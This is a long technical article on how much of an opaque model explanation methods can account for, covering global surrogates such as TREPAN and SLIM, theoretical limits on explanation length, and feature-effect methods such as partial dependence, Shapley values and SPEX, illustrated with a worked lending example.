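# How much of an opaque model an explanation method can explain

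## Simple models fitted to imitate the whole model

Many machine-learning models are opaque, which means that people cannot account for their outputs by inspecting them, either because the models are too large and complex or because their owners withhold access. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining such models. The methods differ in coverage, which is how much of a model an explanation accounts for. A local explanation accounts for one output, or for the outputs on very similar inputs, while a global explanation is meant to hold for every input in a stated domain. Some methods explain only how the outputs depend on the inputs, and others explain parts of the model's internal computation.

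The most direct way to explain everything an opaque model does is to fit a simpler, readable model to its outputs over its whole domain and read that instead. The simpler model, called a global surrogate, can be a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a sum of the effects of individual features. Analysts need only the opaque model's predictions to build one, so the method also works on commercial systems that customers can query but not inspect.

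### Fitting the imitation and scoring it

The analyst starts with a set of inputs, often the model's own training data, and runs the model on each. From here on the true outcomes play no part: if the model refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid, the label for that applicant is still "refuse". An ordinary learning algorithm then fits a tree, say, to these labels. Last, the analyst runs the tree and the model on fresh inputs and counts how often they agree. That percentage is the tree's fidelity. Where the outputs are numbers, the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, or else the average squared difference. In a simplified form of the notation in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), the latter is

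$$D_\mu(g,f)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\big[(g(X)-f(X))^2\big],$$

with $f$ for the model, $g$ for the surrogate and $\mu$ for the distribution of test inputs. That paper deals with surrogates for single decisions, but $\mu$ matters at least as much for global ones. A surrogate has no fidelity as such, only fidelity on some population of inputs, and that population may differ from the one that supplied the data for fitting.

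Take an invented lending model that uses only two facts about an applicant: whether their income is high or low, and whether their file has a flag. It approves high earners and refuses low earners, except that it does the reverse for the 10% of applicants with a flag. A tree with one split, which asks about income and ignores the flag, agrees with the lending model on 90% of applicants despite missing an entire rule. All the disagreements are on flagged applicants, and splitting both branches again on the flag gives four leaves and 100% agreement. The score also depends on the mix of applicants. If the people for whom the flag reverses the model's answer rose from 10% to 40% of the pool, the same tree would agree with the model on only 60%. A small sample may not reveal the problem. Twenty new applicants will include none of these people about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$), and the one-split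 tree then scores 100%.

A tree with four leaves covers every case in the lending model. A model with 20 yes-or-no features is still tiny, but it has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a tree with 32 leaves gives a single answer to an average of 32,768 inputs per leaf. Five questions on the way to a leaf fix five of the features, and the other fifteen can vary. The tree may still be exact, if the model gives the same answer to all the inputs within each leaf, but nobody can tell from the tree whether it does.

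As a decision tree grows, each new split has fewer real examples to draw on. Three hundred patients spread over sixteen leaves average fewer than twenty per leaf, so the lowest splits are based on very little data. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik observed that a tree built to imitate a network can avoid this shortage, because the network can label any input, including invented ones. Their algorithm, TREPAN, makes use of this throughout.

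TREPAN replaces the labels in the training data with the network's predictions, then grows a tree one node at a time. It always expands the node with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network on those inputs. A node that 30% of inputs reach with 80% agreement scores 0.06, so TREPAN expands it before a node that 5% reach with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025. To choose a split, TREPAN generates artificial inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path from the root, drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data. The network labels these inputs too. In the published experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 instances, real and artificial combined, to choose each split. It also uses artificial inputs to decide when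 to stop splitting, drawing them until it can conclude with statistical confidence that a node contains only one class. A split can take the form "at least two of these three conditions", which lets a single node test several conditions. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal nodes.

They tested the trees on four two-class tasks and compared them with trees from C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree from the data without using the network. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

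| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Share of the network's errors that the TREPAN tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

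The extracted trees beat C4.5 on every task and were smaller, most strikingly on protein-coding DNA, where TREPAN needed 10 internal nodes and C4.5 needed 155. They were less consistent at matching the networks' predictions. On the promoter task, the tree and the network disagree on 14.3% of cases, and their accuracies imply that the tree is right and the network wrong on 5.65% of cases. The network errs on 9.4% of cases in all, so someone using the tree to find the network's mistakes would miss more than half of them.

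The invented inputs can also be unrealistic. TREPAN draws each feature separately, which loses the correlations between them, so on loan data it could easily produce a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of employment. The network labels these inputs too, and the tree may use some of its few splits to imitate the network on cases that will never occur.

### Fidelity in recent work

Thirty years later, the figures for rules extracted from neural networks are still in the same range. *Bern2Edge* (2026) reports 91.8% fidelity for rules on a ten-feature telescope data set. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports accuracy instead, with 92.6% to 94% for the rules and 95.1% to 96.3% for the networks. Accuracy is only a rough guide to fidelity. In the best of these configurations, the network is wrong on 3.7% of cases and the rules on 6%. The two disagree on 2.3% of cases if the rules repeat every one of the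 network's errors, but may disagree on as many as 9.7% if they share none.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports a much higher score for surrogates written by a language model. The researchers trained models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or dependency from 25 clinical inputs, and deliberately added a flaw to 24 of the 32 models they audited. GPT-6 Astra could run code that returned a model's predictions but had no other access to the model. Its surrogates, which were sums of linear terms, bends and pairwise products, reproduced the models' outputs on later patients with a mean $R^2$ of 0.976, against 0.959 for a surrogate that the researchers specified themselves. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate (0.941) and logistic regressions the easiest (0.995). Access to the weights hardly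 helped on the two unflawed networks, where $R^2$ was 0.951 with the weights loaded and 0.947 through queries alone.

These numbers are impressive, but the language model's surrogates were much longer than the researchers'. They had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two features, compared with 42 for the researchers' surrogates. Nobody tested the language model with a limit of 42 terms, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from its skill and how much from the extra terms. A clinician also probably can't keep 128 terms in mind, and if so, the surrogate is itself opaque, though somewhat smaller than the original model. The audits that came with the surrogates were still useful. They found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, though a script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. They also reported many other problems, and 15% of the reported problems that Liu and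 Yang could check were not in the model.

A surrogate with high fidelity can still reach its answers differently from the model. If income and credit limit rise and fall together in the data, a surrogate that relies on income can match a model that relies on credit limit almost perfectly. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared twelve ways of condensing a random forest, which averages or takes a vote over many decision trees. Using 67 data sets and 11 simulations, they measured how well each method matched the forest's predictions and, separately, how well it matched the variables and structure that the forest uses. For numerical outcomes, SLIM was the best method overall at matching predictions. Two other methods stood out for matching variables and structure. No method was best on every measure, and the researchers conclude that agreement in predictions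 is not enough to explain a forest.

*Faithful to What?* (2025) reports that a linear surrogate matched a network for medical insurance costs with an agreement score of 0.9186, but predicted the actual costs worse than the network did. The part of the network's behavior that the surrogate missed was small by the agreement score, but it included some of what made the network more accurate than a linear model.

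### Why a shorter description must be wrong somewhere

Better fitting can eventually close these gaps for some models but not for others. An explanation that gives the model's output for every input is itself a set of instructions for computing the model, so it can't be shorter than the shortest possible set of such instructions.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity $K(f)$ of a function $f$ by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao proves that any explanation $g$ with $K(g) < K(f) - c$ differs from $f$ on at least one input, where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the programming language.

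$K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of $f$, which is different from the number of weights in the network. A network with a million weights that had learned exactly the lending rule would have a four-leaf explanation with no error. Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that because readers can absorb only so much, explanations must compress more, and lose more, as parameter counts rise. That follows only if the added parameters make the function more complicated. They surely often do, but no algorithm can compute $K(f)$ in general, so there is no general way to find the minimum length of a perfect explanation for a given large model.

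Some kinds of model can be reproduced exactly by a surrogate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest or boosted ensemble of trees can be converted into the smallest single tree that computes the same function. That tree may still be too large to read. Checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Most surrogates are guaranteed only to agree with the model on a finite set of instances.

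A small tree can express only a tiny fraction of the possible functions. A full tree with 32 leaves over 20 yes-or-no features has 31 questions to choose and 32 answers to fill in, which takes about 166 bits. There are therefore at most $2^{166}$ such trees, against $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible functions of those features. For a function picked at random, even the best tree would almost certainly agree on no more than about 51% of inputs. Rao's proof of a similar theorem shows that nearly any explanation up to roughly 18% of the length of the full table of outputs must disagree with a random function on at least a quarter of inputs. That covers any explanation a person would read. Rao states the theorem for explanations of any length short of the full table, which is too strong, because an explanation that lists 60% of the table and answers "no" to everything else is right about 80% of the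 time. Trained models are nothing like random functions. They work because the world has regularities, and how many of these a particular model has learned is an open question.

Rao also estimates how the size of an explanation grows when some error is acceptable. Take a model of $d$ numerical inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose output never changes faster than $L$ per unit of distance. Cut the input space into a grid and write down one output per cell. To keep the error below $\delta$ everywhere, the grid needs at least $L\sqrt{d}/2\delta$ cells along each side, and for a fixed $d$ the length of the whole description is of order

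$$\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^{d}\log\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right).$$

With $L = 1$ and a tolerated error of 0.1, two inputs need 8 × 8 = 64 cells, and ten inputs need $16^{10}$, or about 1.1 trillion. Halving the tolerated error multiplies the number of cells by about four for two inputs and by about a thousand for ten.

This is an upper bound, so a table of that size always suffices, but a particular model may need much less. A weighted sum of ten inputs, for example, takes eleven numbers. Rao also gives a lower bound and takes it as confirmation that the explosive growth is intrinsic to the problem, but this bound is much weaker. Solved for length, it requires only about $d\log(L/\delta)$ bits, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

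Language models can give different outputs for the same prompt. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend the description-length argument to such systems. They require an explanation to determine the probability of every possible output to any precision, which they call complete faithfulness and which amounts to perfect fidelity. They prove that the length of the explanation, plus a measure of how improbable the correct output is under the system, cannot be much less than the complexity of the correct output given the input. This measure is small for a good system, so if the task is complicated, the explanation has to be long, even if it covers only a single input. Suzuki and Wang concede that nobody can compute the complexity of a task such as writing English. They hypothesize that it is high and cite as support the long failure of smaller programs to do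 the task. They leave open what limits apply to explanations that are only partly right.

None of these theorems shows where the errors are. Rao's guarantees only that the explanation and the model differ on at least one input, which may never occur in practice or may be one of many that matter. Rao distinguishes the average error over the inputs that occur from the worst error over all inputs, and claims that any explanation shorter than $K(f)$ has a positive error by either measure. For the average this cannot be right in general, since a surrogate whose mistakes all lie on inputs that never occur has an average error of zero. Counting only the inputs that occur can also improve the estimate. If data with a thousand features lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, as real data often seem to, another of Rao's bounds lowers the exponent from 1,000 to 10. This reduction applies to the average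 error on such data, but not to inputs that lie off the surface.

### When the inputs change

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified models fail on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. The strings had twenty types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The networks had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions away from the opening brackets they match. They did this perfectly on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, almost perfectly on new patterns, and with about 75% accuracy on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

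Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention step that determines which earlier bracket the network draws on. In one version, they kept only the few main directions of variation in the vectors that the step compares. In another, they replaced each vector with the nearest of a small set of typical ones. With as few as four of the 32 dimensions kept, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were almost all correct. An analyst who studied only the simplified network would therefore have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

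The error can also be in the opposite direction. In another version, the attention step used only the highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original on every test except deep nesting, where it did slightly better, so the analyst would have been too optimistic about the original.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement between the simplified and original networks was consistently lower on the unfamiliar languages, though not on Java with deeper nesting. The gaps were largest where the network has to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head that seems to do this copying reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

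The gap may exist partly because the simplification was fitted to familiar data, and fitting it to a wider range might help. Friedman and colleagues suspect that keeping only the largest variation in the network's activity also discards features that account for little of that variation but matter a great deal for unfamiliar inputs. Their networks were small, and they simplified one component at a time. An ordinary surrogate seems unlikely to do better, because their simplified networks kept the rest of the original network, whereas a tree fitted to outputs shares only its answers on the sample with the network.

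*NeuroRule* (2026) distils networks for three clinical tasks into evolved rules. The rules are mostly a little less accurate than the networks on familiar data, and more accurate on shifted data. The paper takes this as a sign that the rules have captured the underlying principles of the data. That may be true, and a hospital might sensibly prefer the rules, but they don't describe the network in the cases where they are right and it is wrong.

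### Approximation and translation

The surrogates for tabular data described so far all use inputs that people can understand, such as age, blood pressure or a flag on a loan file. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *What do algorithms explain?* that this is not guaranteed. They argue that all explanation algorithms address one question, how to represent a model as a simple function of attributes that people understand, and that this question contains two separate problems.

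Renftle and colleagues write that there is no universal measure of simplicity to weigh against fidelity. The usual measures, such as the depth of a tree, apply only to particular types of model, so there is no agreed way to say whether a sum of 128 terms is simpler than a tree with ten nodes.

The other problem is translating what the model uses into terms people understand. Their example is a spam filter. If the filter uses a single bit, set whenever an email contains the word "money", translation is trivial. If it uses a number computed from the whole text, and that number happens to go up when "money" appears, a translation exists, but someone has to discover it. If the number corresponds to nothing people have a word for, even a one-line formula for the filter explains nothing to its user. Translation also depends on the audience, since a sender's IP address means something to a mail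 server's administrator but little to most people who read mail.

For images, translation and approximation have to be solved together. A surrogate that works on pixel values will be either inaccurate or nearly as complicated as the classifier, because any accurate route from pixels to "dog" is complicated. People describe images in terms such as ears and fur, so a better explanation would first translate the classifier's internal quantities into those terms. It would then approximate only the step from ears and fur to "dog", leaving out how the classifier detects them. Renftle and colleagues describe this joint task as an open challenge and find that translation has received less attention than approximation. Because the surrogate leaves out detection, errors in the translated "ears" attribute can make it score very well when the test starts from the attributes but much worse when the test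 starts from the image.

### Claiming less than the whole domain

When one simple model cannot match the opaque one everywhere, an analyst can fit several. SLIM, which did well in the random-forest comparison, splits the inputs into regions and fits a separate sum of one-feature effects in each. For every candidate split, it fits a model on either side, adds up the squared errors and keeps the split with the smallest total. GUIDE, a related method, looks for features associated with systematic over- or under-prediction by the current model, then splits on the one with the strongest association. For the lending model, the natural regions are the flagged and unflagged applicants, and a tree with one split is exact in each. Together the two trees have the same four leaves as the single exact tree, but someone can check and reject each tree separately. The method struggles when, inside a region,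 the effect of one feature depends strongly on the value of another. There it either loses fidelity or keeps splitting, and as the regions multiply, the reader again has a large model to understand.

Another option is to keep the single surrogate and state where it is reliable. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, recommends combining a global surrogate with local ones, reporting the fraction of test cases in which the local fit is acceptable, and flagging the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable. Such a statement matters more for rule sets than for trees, because a tree always returns an answer and a set of rules may not. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) formally defines a rule set as exhaustive if only one function satisfies all the rules. If several do, the rules leave part of the model's behaviour undetermined, even if every rule is correct.

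Partial coverage also makes scores hard to compare. On a census data set, the *Bern2Edge* rules are 84.5% to 87.2% accurate on the cases they cover, while the networks they imitate are 84.33% to 84.63% accurate on all test cases. The paper concludes that the rules are at least as good as the network on covered cases. But those cases may be easier than average, in which case the network would also be more accurate on them. Testing the rules and the network on the same covered cases would settle the question.

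A surrogate can leave inputs outside its stated domain to the original model. The survey of combinatorial methods describes hybrid models in which an explicit routing rule sends some inputs to a readable component and the rest to an opaque one. In the lending case, the one-split tree could decide for unflagged applicants while the original model decides for flagged ones. Every decision would be the same as before, and the flagged applicants would still have no explanation. In such a hybrid, the readable component makes the decisions for the inputs it receives instead of imitating the opaque model. This partly follows the view that one should deploy readable models from the start rather than explain opaque ones afterwards.

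Deferral makes overall agreement a misleading score. Suppose the readable part handles 70% of cases and matches the original model on 98% of them, while the original handles the other 30%. The hybrid then agrees with the original on 98.6% of all cases. If the original instead handles 60% of cases, and the readable part still matches it on 98% of the rest, agreement rises to 99.2%, but the share of cases with any explanation falls from 70% to 40%.

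## Average feature effects and the interactions they miss

An analyst can summarize a model one feature at a time instead of imitating it. One curve shows how the output changes on average as income rises, and another does this for age. A model with 20 features needs only 20 curves, and every applicant in the data contributes to each curve. However, the curves miss interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

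The lending model usually approves high earners and refuses low earners, but it does the reverse for applicants with the flag, so the flag interacts with income. Half of the applicants have high incomes, and 10% of each income group have the flag.

### Three ways of averaging

Partial dependence is the average output the model would give if every applicant had, say, a high income. The analyst changes everyone's income to "high", leaves their other features alone, runs the model on the altered applicants and averages the results. For feature $j$ at the value $x_j$,

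$$f_j^{PD}(x_j)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x_j,\,x_{-j}^{(i)}\big),$$

where $x_{-j}^{(i)}$ stands for all the other features of applicant $i$. With high incomes all round, the lending model approves the 90% without a flag, which gives 0.9. With low incomes it approves only the flagged 10%, which gives 0.1. If everyone has the flag, the low earners get their loans and the high earners don't, and if nobody has it, the reverse happens. The average is 0.5 both times, so the curve for the flag is flat. A lender that ignored flags and approved a random 90% of high earners and 10% of low earners would have exactly the same two curves.

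Accumulated local effects average changes in the output instead of the output itself:

$$f_j^{ALE}(x_j)=\int_{z_0}^{x_j}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial X_j}\,\middle|\,X_j=z\right]dz.$$

In practice, the analyst divides the feature's range into intervals and groups the cases by interval. For each case, the analyst takes the model's prediction with the feature set to the top of the interval and subtracts its prediction with the feature set to the bottom. The analyst then averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest. In the lending model, moving from low to high income changes the output by +1 for nine applicants in ten and by −1 for the tenth, an average rise of 0.8, which matches partial dependence. For the flag, the changes of +1 and −1 average to zero.

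Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide one output among the features. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep this applicant's values and the analyst draws the others from the population. With $p$ features, the share of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big].$$

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features can be revealed. For a flagged applicant with a high income, the average output is 0.5 before either feature is revealed. Revealing the income first raises it to 0.9, and the flag then lowers it to 0. Revealing the flag first leaves it at 0.5, and the income then lowers it to 0. Income's contribution is therefore the average of +0.4 and −0.5, or −0.05, and the flag's is the average of −0.9 and 0, or −0.45.

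To summarize the whole model, analysts usually average each feature's absolute values over all applicants. For the 90% without a flag, income has an absolute value of 0.45 and the flag 0.05. For the flagged 10%, these values are swapped. The averages are 0.41 for income and 0.09 for the flag. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative effects from cancelling, so the flag's average is not zero, but the direction of the effects is lost. A scoring model with no interaction, which scores high earners 0.82 above low earners and subtracts 0.5 from every flagged applicant's score, has the same two averages. The averages therefore don't show whether the flag lowers every flagged applicant's score or reverses the decision for every flagged applicant.

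### How much of the output single-feature effects can account for

Functional ANOVA makes it possible to measure the loss. It splits a function into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on up to one term that involves everything:

$$f(x)=g_0+\sum_j g_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k}g_{jk}(x_j,x_k)+\dots+g_{1\dots p}(x).$$

Any function has many such splits. The standard one, for independent features, requires each term to average to zero over any one of its features. Only one split meets this requirement, and its terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output.

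In the lending model, the constant is 0.5, the income term is +0.4 for high earners and −0.4 for low earners, and the flag term is zero. The interaction term is the remainder, which is +0.1 for unflagged high earners, −0.1 for unflagged low earners, −0.9 for flagged high earners and +0.9 for flagged low earners. The income term has a variance of 0.16 and the interaction term has a variance of 0.09, for a total of 0.25. Income alone therefore explains 64% of the variation in the output, the flag alone 0% and the interaction 36%.

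No sum of single-feature effects can explain more than 64% of this model's output variation. The one-split tree from the previous section agrees with 90% of the decisions but has an $R^2$ of only 60%. Replacing its answers of 0 and 1 with 0.1 and 0.9 raises its $R^2$ to the 64% limit. This limit depends on the population. If half of the applicants had the flag, the income curve would be flat too, and single-feature effects would explain none of the variation.

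Adding interaction terms recovers the rest, but their number grows quickly. Twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and the full decomposition has 1,048,575 terms besides the constant. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic narrows the search by measuring how much of the output's variance comes from interactions between one feature and all the others. In the lending model it is 0.36 for both features. With more features, the statistic would not show which ones interact with income. There is also no agreed threshold for a strong interaction.

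### What a Shapley value contains

As Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show, Shapley values contain the interactions in a form that nobody can separate out again. The Shapley value of a feature is its own term plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in:

$$\phi_i=f_i+\frac12\sum_{j}f_{ij}+\frac13\sum_{j<k}f_{ijk}+\dots+\frac1d f_{1\dots d}.$$

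For the flagged high earner this gives 0.4 − 0.9/2 = −0.05, as before. That score is misleadingly small, because a low income would have turned the refusal into an approval. A feature can even score exactly zero while taking part in several interactions whose effects have opposite signs.

The same formula shows that Shapley values lose nothing when the model is additive, meaning a sum of single-feature curves. The interaction shares then vanish, and the Shapley values lie exactly on those curves, however jagged they are. When the model isn't additive, the unaveraged values for individual applicants scatter around the curve, which shows that some features interact. In the lending model, high earners' values are 0.45 and −0.05, and flagged applicants' values are 0.45 and −0.45.

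Bordt and von Luxburg also define $n$-Shapley values, which report separate scores for groups of up to $n$ features. With $n=1$ they are ordinary Shapley values, and with $n$ equal to the number of features they are the complete decomposition. For the lending model, $n=2$ is enough. A random forest they trained to predict income from census data relied on interactions of very high order, as did nearest-neighbor classifiers, which decide by looking up the most similar training cases. Listing those cases explains a nearest-neighbor decision, so a model with many interaction terms isn't necessarily hard to explain in other ways.

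Estimating high-order terms is difficult even for a known function. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, whose value depends on a fixed number of features together and not on any smaller group of them. With up to a million samples for each average, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one. With too few samples, the estimates showed lower-order effects that did not exist.

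### Showing the individual curves, then splitting them

The simplest remedy is to plot the individual curves that partial dependence averages. Each of these individual conditional expectation curves shows how the model's output for one applicant would change with income. In the lending model, 90% of the curves rise from 0 to 1 and the other 10% fall from 1 to 0, so the difference is easy to see. But the plot doesn't show what the falling curves have in common, and a few hundred curves from a model with many interactions are hard to read.

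Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, automate the next step with GADGET, a method that looks for regions of the input space where the individual curves agree and draws one average per region. It first shifts each curve so that its mean is zero. This removes differences in level that have nothing to do with the feature, and the researchers prove that any remaining disagreement is due to interactions. GADGET then tries every split on every candidate feature and keeps the one that leaves the smallest total squared distance between the individual curves and their region's average. It repeats the search inside each region. If the candidates include every feature that interacts with the plotted ones, enough splits will reduce the disagreement to zero.

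They illustrate this with a small neural network trained on 500 points from

$$Y=\begin{cases}3X_1+X_3+\varepsilon & \text{if } X_3>0\\ -3X_1+X_3+\varepsilon & \text{if } X_3\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The partial dependence on $X_1$ was almost flat because half of the curves rose steeply and half fell. GADGET split at $X_3=-0.003$, almost exactly where the sign changes, which removed 98.6% of the disagreement among the curves for $X_1$ and 99% across all three features. In the lending model, a split on the flag would remove all of the disagreement. On real data, the regions are often easy to describe. In a model of bike rentals, the effect of the hour of day differs in shape between working days and days off, so the overall average matches neither.

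The 99% is the share of disagreement between curves that the split removed, not the share of output variation explained. If interactions contribute little to the output, a split could leave much of the disagreement they cause without making the regional account much less accurate. Each extra split also adds a curve for every feature, so 20 features and eight regions need 160 curves.

Considering every feature for every split can also produce interactions that are only noise. Herbinger and colleagues guard against this with a permutation test. They shuffle the outcomes in the training data to break their link to the features, retrain the model, and measure how much its individual curves differ. After many repetitions, they keep only the features whose curves differ significantly more in the original model than in the retrained ones. Because the test requires retraining, an outside auditor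 who can only query the model cannot run it.

### When features are correlated

In the lending example so far, flags are equally common among high and low earners. Suppose instead that the lender flags only low earners, and that they still make up 10% of all applicants. Every actual high earner then gets a loan, but the partial dependence at high income is still 0.9, because a tenth of the average comes from flagged high earners, whom the analyst created by changing the income on flagged low earners' applications. The partial dependence at low income is still 0.1, although the model approves 20% of actual low earners.

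The invented cases are a bigger problem in a large model, because its training data contained nothing like them and its outputs for them may be arbitrary. Herbinger and colleagues repeated their experiment with $X_1$ almost equal to $X_3$. The network's $R^2$ on new data fell only from 0.94 to 0.92, but the individual curves now extended far into areas without data, such as small $X_1$ with large $X_3$.

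Accumulated local effects avoid most of this, because they change the feature only slightly and only for cases that already have a value nearby. GADGET found the right feature and roughly the right split when it used these local changes. A single accumulated curve can still mislead. In the correlated example, the output falls as $X_1$ rises if $X_3$ is negative, and rises if $X_3$ is positive. Cases with low $X_1$ mostly have negative $X_3$ and cases with high $X_1$ mostly have positive $X_3$, so the accumulated curve is roughly a V. Every individual effect is a straight line, so the V reflects a difference between groups of cases, not how the output would change for any one of them.

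To compute Shapley values, an analyst must choose how to fill in the absent features. Drawing them from the whole population produces some impossible combinations, but Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the values then recover an additive model exactly, even when features are correlated. Drawing them only from applicants who share the known features gives realistic combinations, but the guarantee then requires independent features. Without independence, a feature that the model ignores can receive credit because it predicts one that the model uses. The first option seems better for finding out what the model computes, and the second for describing its behavior on the applicants it is used on. When features are correlated, Hooker's 2007 generalization of functional ANOVA still gives a unique decomposition, but the variances of the terms no longer simply add up to the total, so a figure like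 64% can't be read as a plain share of the variance.

### Searching for sparse interactions in language models

A 500-word movie review has 124,750 pairs of words and over 20 million triples, too many to test one by one. Recent methods rely on sparsity, the observation that only a few of the possible interactions noticeably affect the output. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although each is positive only when the other is present.

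SPEX hides random subsets of the words and records the model's output for each masked text. It treats the output as a sum of terms, one for every possible group of words. Each term adds its coefficient if the mask hides an even number of the group's words and subtracts it if the number is odd. The masks follow a design that pools the coefficients into 256 bins, usually with at most one large coefficient in each. When SPEX repeats the queries with shifted masks, the sign of that coefficient flips in a pattern that identifies the words in its group. An error-correcting code recovers the pattern despite noise from the small coefficients. SPEX then subtracts the term from every other bin that contains it and repeats the search. This takes about 39,000 model calls for a text of 467 to 973 words.

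The masks hide each word independently with probability one half, so these terms are exactly those of functional ANOVA. Kang and colleagues measured $R^2$ on 10,000 new masks per text. The one-feature column gives the better result from two methods that fit a weighted sum of single words or sentences.

| Task | Length of input | Best one-feature method | SPEX | Average number of terms in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
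| Movie reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Movie reviews | 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 | 118 |
| Movie reviews | 512–1,013 words | 0.61 | 0.73 | 86 |
| Questions on several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |
| Questions on one passage | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 36 |

Including interactions raises the explained variance by 7 to 21 percentage points in these rows, but a quarter to nearly half of the variance on long inputs remains unexplained. Shapley values do far worse, averaging an $R^2$ of −4.78 on the reviews of 512 to 1,013 words, because they are defined to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict the output for masked texts. Where listing every pair was feasible, it sometimes did as well as SPEX, scoring 0.59 to SPEX's 0.57 on questions with 32 to 63 sentences.

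These explanations are all local. An $R^2$ of 0.73 means that SPEX accounts for 73% of the variation in the model's output across masked versions of one review, and it doesn't measure how well SPEX would explain another review. The masked versions are also an extreme case of inputs that never occur, since a typical one is missing half its words. The score gives the original review no more weight than any masked version.

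Some evidence suggests that interactions also matter for real inputs. Kang and colleagues gave a small Llama model a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, followed by a warning that pulling the lever might strain an unstretched muscle. The model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave many words in the warning negative scores, whereas Shapley values gave positive scores to the words around "pulling" and "lever". Deleting the warning raised accuracy to 20.8%, which favors the SPEX scores.

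The later *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) matches SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. The paper found that when a large group of words interacts, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. For the strongest interactions in sentiment and captioning tasks, over 80% of the groups obtained by dropping one member were also among the strongest. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, learn such nested patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the masked outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. It needs only about 200 terms and is 15% to 25% more faithful than one-feature methods. It does poorly when a large group interacts but its subgroups have no effect, as in the lending model with half of the applicants flagged.

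ProxySPEX also reports the interactions of its trees, which may differ from those of the language model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimate of the interactions in the residual, the part of the output that the trees get wrong. This method had lower estimation error than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets, but the correction is noisy. For groups of $k$ features out of $n$, it helps only when the number of model calls is much larger than $n^{k-1}$, which is a million for triples among 1,000 words. The researchers recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. Their scores measure how accurately a method estimates each interaction, not how much of the output the interactions explain. *PolySHAP* (2026) includes interactions in its regression but then converts them back into single-feature Shapley values, which makes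 those values more accurate but doesn't make them explain more of the output.

The highest figure comes from Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They describe a network's output with two kinds of interaction, one that acts when all members of a group are visible and one that acts when at least one is. The 100 strongest interactions reproduced the outputs on every masked version of an input with an $R^2$ of 0.997, for image classifiers and for language models with up to 14 billion parameters. But they chose only about ten words, phrases or image patches per input as variables. Ten variables give 1,024 masked versions and 2,048 possible interactions. SPEX also reached 1.00 on reviews of 8 to 15 words and fell to 0.71 on the longest, so most of the difference between the two methods' results probably comes from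 the number of variables.

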